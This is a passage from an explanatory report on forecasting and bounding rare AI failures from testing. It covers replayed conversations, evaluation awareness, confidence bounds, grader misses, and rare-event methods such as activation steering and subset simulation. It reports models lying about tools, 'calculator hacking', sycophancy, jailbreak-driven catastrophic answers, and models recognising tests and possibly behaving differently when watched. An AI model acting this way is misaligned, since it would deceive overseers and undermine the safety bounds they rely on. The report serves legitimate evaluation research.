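The first factor compares the same model in the same simulated environment on old and new conversations, so it reflects changes in what users ask. The second compares simulated and live answers to the same kind of traffic, so it reflects flaws in the environment. The two can cancel. If using old conversations doubles the predicted rate and a poor environment halves it, the forecast is accurate only by chance.

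The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the miss on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software behind the live product. They have since fixed this difference. An operator can check for this kind of flaw before a release by replaying the current model's conversations and comparing the simulated failure rates with the known ones. If they disagree, the forecast for the next model may be unreliable.

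Changes in what users ask mattered less here, but all four models served the same product within eight months. For a typical category, rates varied more during one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, though updates to the standing instructions may explain part of that. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have worked better.

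### Public conversations and simulated tools

Because outside auditors cannot read OpenAI's traffic, the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 from users who agreed to publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each model. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The method picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

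*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) singled out six categories connected with tools and long tasks, including calculator hacking and lying about tools. Errors on those six were about 37 times as large as on the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the models had few occasions to misuse a tool. An auditor could reasonably use WildChat to estimate how often a chatbot produces hateful content, but not how a coding agent will behave.

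WildChat may still be useful for ranking models. For 11 models from several companies, a WildChat ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations designed to draw out serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as overconfidence. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is not evidence about severe failures.

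Coding agents need a different approach to the environment, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tool responses for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave this simulator the original task record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services.

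To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots, and the sample included only tasks for which the researchers had the full state of the code. The researchers also tested the simulation more directly by replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks. The misalignment rates in these replays were close to the real ones, though only just within the margin of error, according to OpenAI.

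OpenAI has kept using the method. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result compares the two models only on tasks that OpenAI's employees set, so a customer's agent with different tools would need its own simulation.

### When a model recognises the test

Every transfer argument assumes that an input has the same elicitation probability in testing and in deployment. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make this assumption false, because the model may behave differently in a test.

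Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label complete conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests. Most of the cues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The mistakes on real traffic mostly involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

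A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the chains of thought for reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming. It appeared in 62% to 76% of the samples from traditional alignment tests and in 0.12% of real traffic. Explicit statements about being in an alignment test were rarer, appearing in 1.2% to 26.8% of the test samples and 0.018% of real traffic.

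A pessimistic calculation shows what such detection rates could do to a bound. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and fails at a rate *f* otherwise. If it recognises a share *d* of the test and mistakes a share *m* of real use for a test, then

test failure rate = (1 − *d*) × *f*  and  deployment failure rate = (1 − *m*) × *f*.

With *d* = 98.9% and *m* = 5.4%, the failure rate in deployment is 86 times the rate in the test, even if the inputs are otherwise perfectly matched. A reported bound of 0.1% would become 8.6%. With *d* = 100%, the test gives no bound, because a model would pass whatever its failure rate in deployment. With *d* = 5.1%, the figure for simulated traffic, the two rates are practically equal.

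Real models are unlikely to be this consistent, and the evidence on how much they change their behaviour is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far a model's own values bias its answers, and found that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias. But Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 model can largely distinguish tests from real use internally, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may instead behave worse in a simulation because it infers that its actions have no consequences. A bound from the test would then be loose but still sound.

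The developers of Beam, a language model, compare how often it writes about being tested in their safety tests and in live traffic, and treat a high rate in the tests as a sign that the tests look contrived. But they warn in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that if a model's behaviour depends on any cue that differs between testing and use, a finite set of behavioural tests cannot determine how it will behave in use. This holds whether the model is gaming the test or is merely brittle.

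Replayed conversations remove most cues that a model is being tested, but perhaps not all. Li and colleagues found that how much a conversation looks like a test depends on which model wrote its earlier replies, even after they regenerated the last nine messages with another model. The detection rates for simulated traffic come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own old conversations. In an actual forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older one began, and it might notice the switch. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI does, but they studied differences between companies' models, so it is unclear how much of the problem this solves.

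### What ordinary traffic leaves out

Williams and colleagues give the example of a model that fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss. The simulation has only about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one such failure, yet a service with 10 million conversations a day would suffer one a day on average. If the failure does appear once in the simulation, the estimated rate will be one in a million, ten times too high. Making the simulation perfectly realistic would not help, because the problem is that it contains too few conversations. In its own experiments, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Deliberately oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards could make it possible to measure rarer failures.

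A larger sample of ordinary traffic would reveal little about how well the new model resists attackers. Some of the recorded users were hostile, but they wrote their messages to defeat the old model. A replayed conversation also ends after one reply, so it doesn't test what happens when an attacker reads the new model's refusal and tries something else. OpenAI therefore tests Astra's resistance separately, with automated attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns.

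Old conversations also cannot contain requests that only a new product makes possible. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show robustness to a sudden jump in what a model can do. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced always-on agents called dots, built on Astra, and no archive of chats could show how people would use them. The same problem arises on a smaller scale if the operator lets the assistant with a memory use a calendar. None of the old conversations will include a request to move a medical appointment and tell a colleague why. The operator can keep the forecast for letters and questions if the new tool doesn't change how the assistant handles them, but has to count every calendar request as untested.

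## How many passed tests a bound needs

Suppose the operator of the assistant with a memory samples conversations at random from real use, replays each one with a new version and finds no leaks. If the samples are independent and the grader catches every leak, the number of passes alone gives an upper bound on the failure rate *p*.

### Counting passes and failures

Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

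(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if n tests all pass, the failure rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 30,000 tests all pass, the failure rate is therefore at most 1 in 10,000. If the test inputs come from a different mix than the deployment inputs, with a maximum density ratio of 3.5, the operator needs 105,000 passes for the same bound on the failure rate in deployment.

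The 95% means that an operator who follows the rule has at most a 5% chance of stating a bound that is too low, whatever the true failure rate is. It doesn't mean that 95% of systems with a clean run meet the bound. If an operator tested only systems that fail once in 5,000 uses, about one in 400 would pass 30,000 tests, and the stated bound would be false for every one that passed.

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra tests. The bound is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, 4.6/*n* at 99% and 6.9/*n* at 99.9%. Moving from 95% to 99.9% while keeping the same bound therefore takes a little over twice as many tests and reduces the chance of error fiftyfold. Tightening the bound takes more testing, because halving it always requires twice as many tests.

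When some tests fail, the standard method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. For *k* failures in *n* tests, the upper bound is the rate *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over *i* from 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tests out of *n*. With *k* = 0 this reduces to the zero-failure formula.

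| Failures in 30,000 tests | Upper bound, per 10,000 | Bound divided by observed rate | Tests needed to reach 1 in 10,000 with this many failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | – | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 47,400 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 77,500 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 169,600 |
| 100 | 39 | 1.2 | 1,181,000 |

The bound gets closer to the observed rate as failures accumulate. After a run with no failures, the operator can't tell whether the true rate is just under the bound or a thousand times lower.

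In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use the two-sided interval, which splits the permitted chance of error equally between the two ends. At 95% confidence, its upper limit after *n* tests with no failures is about 3.7/*n*, and its lower limit is zero. They apply it at 99% confidence to a single prompt, where the only randomness is in the model's answer. In their example, the model gave no harmful answers at one randomness setting and four at a higher one, so a bound from the first setting can't be relied on at the second. For single prompts, they also compute lower bounds that hold with certainty.

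### From a failure rate to a number of uses

An operator may want to keep the chance of any failure in *N* uses below 5%. Since *R*(*N*) is at most *N* × *p*, a failure rate of 0.05/*N* is low enough. Setting 3/*n* equal to 0.05/*N* gives *n* = 60*N*. An assistant that holds a million conversations a day would need 60 million passed tests to cover one day.

Passing as many tests as there will be uses gives very little assurance. If *n* = *N*, the upper bound on *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so the chance of at least one failure in *N* uses could be as high as 95%.

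The calculation changes when harm takes several steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must pass a series of milestones to complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Testers start the agent at each milestone and record whether it gets past. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten tests at each. The testers want to show, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10, because the agent then needs four successes in total rather than four in a row. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in deployment than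 in the test, whatever has happened earlier, and the test does not check this assumption.

### The limits that safety engineers reached

Engineers faced numbers like these long before language models. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that they began an earlier paper in response to requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would have to run without a failure for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 342 years.

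Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not feasibly establish the reliability of such software. They also found that reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the record of faults found and fixed, did not remove the need for excessive testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that dependability requirements are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Littlewood later wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability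 is difficult to demonstrate by probabilistic testing.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

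Language models are easier to test because many copies can run at once and a reply takes seconds. If a sample as large as OpenAI's 1.3 million replayed conversations contained no failures, it would bound the failure rate at about 1 in 430,000. Road testers can't come close to that in a comparable time. Even at that rate, though, a service with 10 million conversations a day could have about 23 failures a day. To establish a much lower bound, testers need a method that makes failures more common in the sample than in use.

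### What prior evidence can add

An operator may have other reasons to trust the assistant, such as a review of its design or the record of an earlier version. The operator can combine this evidence with test results using Bayes' rule. Suppose the operator considers only two possibilities, that the assistant never leaks or that it leaks once in 10,000 conversations, and gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the first. Each pass multiplies these odds by 1/(1 − 0.0001). About 7,500 passes raise them to 19 to 1, a 95% probability that the assistant never leaks. Starting from even odds, the operator would need about 29,400 passes.

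The prior evidence saved about 22,000 tests, but the operator was already 90% sure before running any. If the design review overlooked a fault, the final figure is too optimistic, and the 7,500 passes will probably not reveal it. The number of tests needed also depends on which alternatives the operator compares. If the good version leaks once in 20,000 conversations instead of never, clean runs distinguish the two versions half as well, and the operator needs about 15,000 passes.

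Confidence that a system has no extremely rare failures has to rest almost entirely on evidence from before the test. If a system either never fails or fails on average once in a billion hours, 10,000 hours without a failure change the odds between the two by a thousandth of one percent, so the test should leave anyone's confidence almost unchanged.

An operator with no relevant evidence might treat every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* straight passes, the chance that the next *N* uses all go well is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *N* + 1). After 30,000 passes, the chance of another 30,000 uses without a failure is only about 50%.

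### Tests that fail together

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. A tester with 300 hazardous requests may reword each one 25 times to get 7,500 prompts. If the system passes them all, counting each prompt as a separate test gives a bound of 3/7,500, or 0.04%.

Suppose, however, that the assistant fails on every wording of 0.5% of requests and never fails on the rest. A random set of 300 requests has a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of containing none of the bad ones. All 7,500 prompts then pass, and the tester reports a bound less than a twelfth of the true failure rate. A bound stated at 95% confidence should be too low at most 5% of the time.

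The cautious approach is to count each request as one trial, which fails if any of its 25 wordings fails. The bound is then 3/300, or 1%. It holds however closely the wordings are related, because a request is at least as likely to fail on at least one of its 25 wordings as on a single wording picked at random. The 300 requests still have to be independent draws.

This bound may be 25 times looser than necessary if the wordings actually fail independently. Survey statisticians measure clustering with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent wordings and 1 for wordings that always fail together. The 7,500 prompts are then worth roughly

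7,500 / (1 + 24ρ)

independent ones, or about 2,200 when ρ is 0.1 and 580 when ρ is 0.5. Unfortunately, a clean run provides no estimate of ρ, since nobody can see whether failures cluster when there are none. An estimate from an older version that failed more often would help only if the new version's failures cluster in the same way. A tester who wants a tighter bound would usually do better to collect new requests than to reword the old ones again.

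Test conditions can also create dependence. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor decides the outcome of a whole series of attempts. If the factor is present with probability *r* and every attempt succeeds when it is, two attempts both succeed with probability *r*, rather than the *r*² expected if they were independent. A faulty server could have the same effect. If one server in 100 runs without the assistant's output filter and the operator sends all 30,000 tests to a single server, the tests amount to only one trial for this fault, and there is a 99% chance that none of them will encounter it.

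### Failures that the grader misses

If the grader misses failures, the operator can only bound the rate of flagged answers. By the formula given earlier, the flagged rate is TPR × *p* plus some false alarms, so it is at least TPR × *p*. Dividing by TPR gives

*p* ≤ flagged rate / TPR.

The operator should therefore take the upper bound on the flagged rate and divide it by the share of failures that the grader catches. If 30,000 answers pass a grader that catches half of all failures, the bound on the true rate is 1 in 5,000.

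Measurements of this share vary widely. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tests eight automated graders on the same 1,040 answers, 48 of which a human annotator had labelled as failures. The table applies the correction to four of these graders, assuming each flagged none of 30,000 new answers.

| Grader | Labelled failures caught | Corrected bound, per 10,000 | Bound with a cautious estimate of the share caught, per 10,000 |
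|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 of 48 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 of 48 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 of 48 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 of 48 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

The last column uses the lower 95% Clopper-Pearson limit on the share of failures caught, to account for the small number of labelled failures. Each bound in that column combines two estimates, and either could be wrong 5% of the time, so the bound is guaranteed only 90% confidence. An operator who wants 95% overall can calculate each estimate at 97.5%.

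The correction also assumes that the labelled failures resemble the ones that occur in use. Wan and colleagues' 48 labelled failures came from a single attack method on two small Llama models, and one person labelled them. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to requests for misinformation. If every failure on a service were a fake news story, it would catch a much smaller share than 13 in 48, and the corrected bound would be too low. No correction gives a bound for a kind of failure that the grader never catches, such as letters that only hint at an illness.

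False alarms are easier to handle than misses, because people can read the few flagged answers and discard the mistakes. To show directly that the grader misses fewer than 1 failure per 10,000 unflagged answers, people would have to read 30,000 of those answers and find no failures.

### Patching and testing again

Suppose that 3 of the 30,000 tests fail, which gives a bound of 2.6 in 10,000. The team patches the assistant and reruns the same tests, and they all pass. Reporting a bound of 1 in 10,000 would be a mistake, because the rule of three assumes that the system was in its final form before the tests were drawn, and the team changed it in response to them. If the patch only blocks the three failing prompts, the second run was certain to be clean, even though the failure rate in use has hardly changed.

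The team should test the patched version on fresh items. An operator that samples its own traffic can easily draw more items, but one that relies on a fixed suite will eventually run out.

Even with fresh items, a team that keeps trying may eventually pass by chance. If the true rate is slightly above 1 in 10,000 and the patches do nothing, each round of 30,000 tests has nearly a 5% chance of passing. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. The team can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the rounds. Ten rounds at 0.5% each would take 53,000 tests per round. If the team doesn't know how many rounds it will need, it can allow 2.5% for the first round and halve the allowance each time, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first round then takes 36,900 tests, and each later round takes 6,900 more than the one before.

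A similar error arises when a team extends a disappointing run. It might plan 30,000 tests, continue to 47,400 if exactly one fails, and continue to 63,000 if exactly two have failed by then. Each stopping point would give a valid 95% bound if the team had chosen it in advance. But if the team can extend the run in this way, a system that fails just over once in 10,000 uses has a 9.4% chance of passing, above the 5% that a 95% bound allows. This figure includes runs with two failures in the first 30,000 tests, which continue straight to 63,000. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that a rule needs its own calibration if testers choose the number of tests or the criterion for passing after seeing results.

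Choosing the best of several candidates also requires a correction. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method for choosing the prompt of a language model used as a safeguard. The method generates *N* candidate prompts from training data, tests them all on a separate dataset, and divides the permitted chance of error by *N* before computing each Clopper-Pearson bound. With 20 candidates and no failures, the bound on each is about 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. The operator can then pick any candidate, provided it fixed the 20 before looking at the separate dataset.

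### Certificates over a chosen distribution of prompts

Some researchers apply these methods to prompts they generate themselves. They write a program that draws prompts at random from a specified distribution, run the model on a sample, and report a Clopper-Pearson interval for the chance of a bad answer. The result is a certificate for that distribution. Independence is easy to guarantee because the program controls the draws. *Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for writing such specifications. The first line of each specification declares the confidence level, the number of samples and the estimation method.

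One such certificate measures bias. It uses prompts that differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as the gender of the person described, and adds the same random prefix to all of them. The prefix may be a string of random tokens, a mixture of known jailbreaks, or a jailbreak with added noise. Each certificate gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate of unbiased answers, based on 50 random prefixes. On prompts about people's professions, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.8% of the time without a prefix, but the average interval was 80% to 96% when the prefixes were mixtures of jailbreaks. The distribution covers typical prefixes of each kind, not the most harmful ones. The grader for these prompts agreed with human judgements of bias in only 76% of cases, and the intervals don't account for its mistakes.

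Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extend the approach to conversations. They took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal, they had three language models write questions that were related to it but less harmful, and kept 100. They then linked questions with similar meanings and drew sequences in four ways:

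- **Random:** the questions need not be related, and each has a 20% chance of a jailbreak prefix.
- **Path:** each question is linked to the next.
- **Harmful ending:** the questions form a path, and the last one closely resembles the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive:** the next question tends to move towards the goal if the model answers and away from it if the model refuses.

For each goal and sampling method, the researchers drew 50 sequences and had GPT-4o decide whether any answer was catastrophic. The table gives the median 95% intervals for cybercrime for four of the six models.

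| Model | Random | Path | Harmful ending | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

The lower limits are informative, because a model that gives a catastrophic answer in at least 72% of sampled conversations is plainly unsafe on those questions. The upper limits are much less useful for deciding whether a model is safe enough, because with 50 samples even a model that never fails has an upper limit of 7.1%. Each interval also has a 5% chance of error, so as many as three or four of 68 intervals could be expected to miss the true value.

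The upper limit depends heavily on the choice of distribution. Claude Sonnet 4's is 20.5% for random questions and 46.7% for paths with a harmful ending, while DeepSeek-R1 does worst on random questions. None of the four distributions matches ordinary use, where few people ask about these subjects and some questions are much more common than others. Wang and colleagues drew questions with equal weight, and the density ratio between their sequences and real conversations is unknown.

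An attacker isn't limited to these distributions either. Even the adaptive version chooses from 100 prepared questions, so it leaves out attackers who read the model's last answer and write a new question in response. Taking more samples would narrow the intervals without covering those attackers. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) applies the same kind of certificate to a less hostile setting, the chance that a model correctly answers questions in areas such as precision medicine. There, the main check is whether the program's prompts resemble those that clinicians would write.

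## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

Random tests that produce no failures give only an upper bound on the failure rate. Estimating the rate itself requires observing failures. The standard error after *n* samples, as a fraction of the true rate *p*, is about 1/√(*np*), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, that takes about 10 million conversations. Rare-event methods reduce this number by sampling more heavily where failures are common and then correcting the estimate for the skewed sampling.

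### Importance sampling

Let *P*(*z*) be the probability of case *z* in the distribution that the operator cares about. A case can be an input, an answer or both. In importance sampling, the tester draws cases from a different distribution *Q*, the proposal, which produces more failures, and gives each case the weight *w*(*z*) = *P*(*z*)/*Q*(*z*). This is the density ratio from earlier, applied to a single case. If *f*(*z*) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, then

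*p* = Σ *P*(*z*) *f*(*z*) = Σ *Q*(*z*) *w*(*z*) *f*(*z*),

so the average of *w*(*z*) *f*(*z*) over samples from *Q* is an estimate of *p*. The second sum only multiplies and divides by *Q*(*z*), which works as long as *Q*(*z*) is above zero for every case that can occur and fail.

Suppose a proposal makes the assistant leak in 20% of samples, and every leak has a weight of 0.00005 because it is 20,000 times as common in the proposal as in use. A run of 1,000 samples then contains about 200 leaks, and the estimated leak rate in use is 200 × 0.00005 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 6% of that estimate, which is smaller than the error from 10 million plain samples.

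This example is unusually easy because all leaks have equal weight. Suppose instead that half of all real leaks are health disclosures, but that these make up only 0.1% of the proposal's samples and other leaks make up 19.9%. Each health disclosure then has about 200 times the weight of any other leak, and the standard error rises to 50%. There is also a 37% chance that 1,000 samples contain no health disclosures. In that case, the estimate is about half the true rate, but the standard error calculated from the run is still about 6%.

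The ideal proposal distribution would draw only failures, in proportion to how common they are in use. Every weight would then equal the failure probability *p*, so one sample would be enough. Building that distribution requires already knowing *p*, so practical methods search for a close approximation.

### Drawing harmful answers from a steered model

A model may refuse a request a hundred times and still give a harmful answer on the next attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this by putting each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT to five models 10,000 times, without any jailbreaks. They also recorded the single answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

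| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when they answer each request once, but not when they answer it 10,000 times. Some of the increase in flagged requests may come from grader errors. With 10,000 answers per request, a grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless.

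Ten thousand answers per request is too many for routine testing, so the researchers made a proposal by altering the model. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of that direction from the activations while the model writes makes it refuse less often. This technique is called activation steering.

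The weight of an answer is the original model's probability of writing it divided by the steered model's. Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the weight is a product of per-token ratios. If the original model opens with "Here" 0.1% of the time and the steered model 50%, the weight after that token is 0.002. Small differences at each token multiply over a long answer and can make the weights very uneven, so the researchers considered two ways of keeping the models close. One is to have the steered model write only the first few tokens and then hand over to the original, after which every ratio is 1. The other is to mix the two models' probabilities at each token. The researchers tuned the steering strength, handover point and mixing share on a tenth of the requests, then used the same settings for every request.

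With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Across their experiments, the researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and about 500 samples to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. They also measured rates of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. The advantage over plain sampling was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

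The comparison leaves out the rarest failures because Angell and colleagues excluded every request for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer. This removed about four in five requests for Olmo-3-7B. The reference figures for the remaining requests could still be imprecise. For example, a request with ten harmful answers in 10,000 has a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%.

The researchers then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the probability for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about 1 in a million to 19% in its worst rewording. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be an overestimate, but direct sampling supported the pattern. For a subset of 100 requests, the researchers sampled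 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each original request and to its worst rewording. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings.

Plain sampling can't confirm the low estimates in the same way. For one request the estimate was 5 in a trillion, and nobody can tell from samples whether the true figure is that low or the steered model never produced the kind of harmful answer that the original would. Even if the figure is right, it applies to one wording, so an operator who wants the failure rate in deployment still has to average over the wordings that users choose. Researchers can also use the estimates with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast the worst case in a larger set of requests.

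The method requires access to the model's weights, so an operator who rents a model from its developer can't steer it and would have to ask the developer to run the test. The experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering. The formula extends to whole conversations, but the tester would need a simulated user to write the later messages.

### Learning which inputs fail

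A tester without access to the weights can change the inputs instead. This works best if failures cluster, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found strong clustering in school mathematics. They used nine word problems with blanks for names and numbers, each with roughly 100,000 possible versions. A model failed a version if the most common of several sampled answers was wrong. The grader can check every answer exactly, although a wrong answer to a maths problem is not a safety failure.

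One problem asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. The fraction of blue balls can take 31 values, yet 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved 2/7. In one failure, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a similar weakness in a problem about sugar and water, where 86% of its failures involved a ratio in which the number for cups of water was 1. It tended to convert the cup into teaspoons, which the problem doesn't call for.

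To exploit such patterns, the researchers used the cross-entropy method, which learns a proposal from the failures found so far:

1. Draw a batch of problems with every value of every blank equally likely, and record the failures.
2. For each blank, calculate how often each value occurs among the failures, weighting each failure by *P*/*Q* to undo the bias of the current proposal.
3. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those frequencies, and draw the next batch from it.
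4. After ten rounds, mix the original distribution back in with a share of 10% to 50%.
5. Estimate the failure rate by importance sampling from the mixture.

If the proposal ended up drawing 2/7 half the time, those problems would be 15.5 times as common as before, so each failure among them would count as 1/15.5 of a failure. Failures would turn up about 13 times as often overall.

The method's largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit. The saving for every other pairing of model and problem was at most a factor of about 17. The method saved almost nothing on one problem where Gemini's failures were common and spread out. Savings tended to grow when the researchers took a majority vote over more answers, because voting removes one-off slips and leaves the errors that a model makes every time.

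The estimates separate models that look alike on an ordinary benchmark. On one problem, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but their failure rates were 2.5, 3.3 and 6.1 in 10,000. "Five nines" in the title means 99.999% reliability, or 1 failure in 100,000. The lowest rate Kim and colleagues estimated from observed failures was higher, about 1.7 in 10,000.

They checked their 99% confidence intervals by repeating each estimate 100 times and counting how often the interval contained a reference value. To make this practical, they resampled 16 to 40 stored answers per problem instead of generating new ones, so the estimates could not reflect any mistake absent from the stored answers. They calculated savings only for settings whose intervals contained the reference value about as often as they should. An operator with a real application has no reference value, so they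 can't use this check to find and discard the settings that fail it.

The method can improve its proposal only after it has found some failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a batch of 1,000 problems contains a failure only 1% of the time, and a batch without failures leaves the proposal unchanged. Larger batches are more likely to contain failures, but the extra testing cancels out what the method saves.

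### Reaching rare failures in stages

Subset simulation avoids waiting for the first failure by using near misses. It needs a severity score rather than a pass or fail, and it breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If *F*₁, *F*₂, …, *F*ₘ are events of increasing severity, each contained in the one before, and *F*ₘ is the failure itself, then

*p* = Pr(*F*₁) × Pr(*F*₂ given *F*₁) × … × Pr(*F*ₘ given *F*ₘ₋₁).

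Four factors of one in ten make one in 10,000, and a tester can measure each factor with a modest number of samples.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to answers that run to tens of thousands of tokens or repeat themselves endlessly, both of which waste computing power. Their tool, RareTrap, only needs to send prompts and read answers. It generates each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and using a small second model to convert them into 40 tokens, so a slight change to the numbers gives a related prompt.

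One experiment estimates how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, produces at least 20,000 tokens. RareTrap first sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers, all at least 878 tokens long. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, accepting a new prompt only if its answer also reaches 878 tokens, until it again has 1,000. The longest tenth of the new answers sets the next threshold, and the process repeats.

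| Stage | Threshold in tokens | Share of the stage's prompts that reach it | Share of all random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 10% | 10% |
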